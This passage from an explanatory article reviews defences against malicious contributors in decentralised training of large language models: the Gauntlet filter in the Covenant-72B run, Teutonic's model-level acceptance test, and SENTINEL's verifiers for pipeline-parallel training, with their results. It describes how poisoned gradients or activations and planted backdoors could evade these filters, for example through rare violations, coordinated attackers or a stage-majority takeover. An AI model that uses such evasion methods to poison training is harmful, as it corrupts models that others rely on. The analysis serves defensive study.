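Covenant-72B did better than Llama 2 on two of the seven tests after training on little more than half as much text. The models also differ in the content of their training text and in other details, so the table does not isolate the effect of open participation. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) called Covenant-72B "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

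A finished model does not show how many attacks occurred or how many the filter stopped. On average, 24.4 workers submitted pseudo-gradients in each round and Gauntlet accepted 16.9, leaving out almost a third. Some may have been excluded only because of the limit of 20. Others were excluded for failed checks, low quality or suspected copying, and the averages do not separate sabotage from honest mistakes. The problems Templar described partway through the run were mundane. The validator ran out of memory, and workers fell out of step or submitted late.

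Perhaps nobody seriously tried to ruin the model. Participants had to supply expensive hardware and earned money for useful work, which gave them more reason to cheat for payment than to sabotage training. If someone did plant a backdoor, ordinary benchmarks would probably not reveal it.

The run shows that it is computationally practical for a server to screen contributions by trial loss at this scale, and that false rejections did not prevent the model from learning. Unlike RGCF, Gauntlet needs no separate network, because the validator runs the model being trained on small samples of text.

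### What happened to the network

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind the run, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control of Bittensor and suspending payments to Covenant's projects, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The next day, Steeves denied that he could suspend such payments (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*). Dare said Covenant would continue its work on decentralised training elsewhere.

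The dispute was about control of the network, not a failure of the filter, but Gauntlet also depends on a trusted party. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator that had staked the most cryptocurrency supplied both the official copy of the model and the list of the top 15 workers. If that validator had been dishonest, it could have accepted any contributions it liked.

Within days, Steeves replaced Covenant's system with a new one called Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026) quotes him as saying that he wrote the original version of the old mechanism and that it was too limited. His complaint was about the mechanism forcing everyone onto the same hardware, not about attacks.

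Teutonic accepts or rejects whole models. A participant trains the current best model further and submits the result as a challenger. The evaluator runs both models on the same text and estimates how much lower the challenger's loss is. It accepts the challenger only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the average improvement exceeds 0.0015. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a model card from August 2026, lists 2,163 contests over 70 days, of which challengers won 203. If every challenger's true improvement had been exactly 0.0015, about two would have won by chance at the default significance level of 0.001.

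This removes Gauntlet's second weakness, because the evaluator tests every submission before it can affect the model. But Teutonic gives up averaging, which is the main benefit of distributed training. About nine in ten contests contributed nothing to the final model. A backdoored challenger can still win if it lowers the loss on ordinary text.

The resulting model has 8.6 billion parameters and averaged 62% across 11 benchmarks, compared with 58% for Covenant-72B. Participants could train on any data they liked, so this difference does not measure how well the acceptance test works.

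### Filtering when each worker holds a few layers

Gauntlet needs workers that can each train a complete copy of the model. Pipeline-parallel training lowers this requirement because each worker runs only one stage of the model. Workers exchange activations (the outputs of their layers) and gradients, so the server can't test a complete gradient from any single worker. A bad activation from an early stage can also make honest workers at later stages look malicious.

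SENTINEL, by Dolatabadi and colleagues, places trusted verifiers between the stages. The verifiers keep a moving average of the activations at each stage, computed like local momentum with β = 0.9 but from all the stage's workers together, and a similar average of the gradients. They measure each worker's distance from these averages using the three distance measures compared earlier and the share of entries with the opposite sign. They flag a worker if any of the four measures is abnormal.

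The threshold adapts to recent honest behaviour. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of recent valid distances, the verifier flags a distance Γ when

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k · (q₃ − q₁).

With quartiles of 9 and 11, a median of 10 and k = 1.5, SENTINEL accepts distances between 7 and 13. If distances were normally distributed, k = 1.5 would flag about 4% of honest ones, and reducing this to 1% would require a k of about 1.9. SENTINEL adjusts k during training to keep the false alarm rate near a chosen value, such as 1%.

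A worker is banned after five violations, or immediately if its distance is 100 times the threshold. A run of 100 clean steps cancels one violation, so an honest worker can recover from an occasional anomaly. But an attacker could also misbehave about once every hundred steps without reaching five violations. When a verifier flags a worker, it notifies the verifiers at later stages so that they don't flag their own workers for the effects. The verifiers also send back the stored average gradient for that mini-batch.

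In a test where attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier, SENTINEL caught every attacker without false alarms by comparing workers with a moving average. When the verifiers used only the current step's average, they still caught every attacker, but 77% of the workers they flagged were honest, and the final loss was 6.25 instead of 3.83.

### SENTINEL's results

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested more than 75 attack set-ups and described the F1 scores as consistently above 90%. But in their main table, 16 of the 24 set-ups score above 90%, and four score zero. In the results below, which come from that table and further tests, either 25% or 37.5% of the workers at each stage were malicious.

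| Test | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 12 attacks on activations, one at a time | 88–100% |
| 12 attacks on gradients, one at a time | 0% for four, 86–100% for eight |
| Mixed attacks, three datasets | 87–90% |
| Four attacks on activations, 256 workers | 41–100% |
| Four attacks on activations, model with 1.2 billion parameters | 0–100% |
| Mixed attacks on activations, model with 4 billion parameters | 80% |

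The attacks that SENTINEL missed were mostly mild, as the losses reported earlier show. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it caught 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested SENTINEL against attackers who knew how the defence worked. These attackers tracked the same moving average as the verifiers and drifted away from it in a chosen direction, and SENTINEL caught all of them. This is encouraging, but FLDetector also looked strong until outsiders designed an attack against it. Coordination made detection harder, and false alarms rose sharply when more than 60% of the malicious workers acted together.

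SENTINEL needs conditions that an open run may not provide. Every worker in the warm-up must be honest, and the warm-up lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in most experiments. Trusted machines must run the first and last layers. Honest workers must also form a majority at every stage, not just overall. The experiments with 25% malicious workers ensured this by placing two attackers among the eight workers at each of 16 stages. Assigning the same 32 attackers to stages at random would have left at least one stage without an honest majority more than 80% of the time.

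Dolatabadi and colleagues proved that random assignment preserves a majority at every one of p stages, each with d workers, with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of attackers b satisfies

b ≤ dp/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/ε)).

For 16 stages of eight workers each and ε = 1%, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. With 100 workers per stage, the formula allows about 490 attackers among 1,600 workers, or 31%.

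The most realistic test ran 128 workers on Amazon cloud machines in different places, and Amazon could withdraw the machines at any time. SENTINEL kept the attacks from disrupting training, while an unprotected run was disrupted. The network was real, but the researchers chose which machines were malicious and how those machines behaved.

Strangers did take part in a live run by the same company, Pluralis Research, described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). In that run, 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics processors, helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the loss stayed close to that of a conventional run. This is good evidence that pipeline training can survive unreliable machines, but it does not measure SENTINEL's accuracy, because calculating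 an F1 score requires knowing which machines were malicious.

Agora also has an Authorizer, which verifies a machine's software before admitting it. This check does not cover the activations the machine sends afterwards. The Authorizer assigns new machines to the stages that are short of workers rather than at random, so the formula above does not apply. An attacker who added many machines while one stage was short of workers could gain a majority there.
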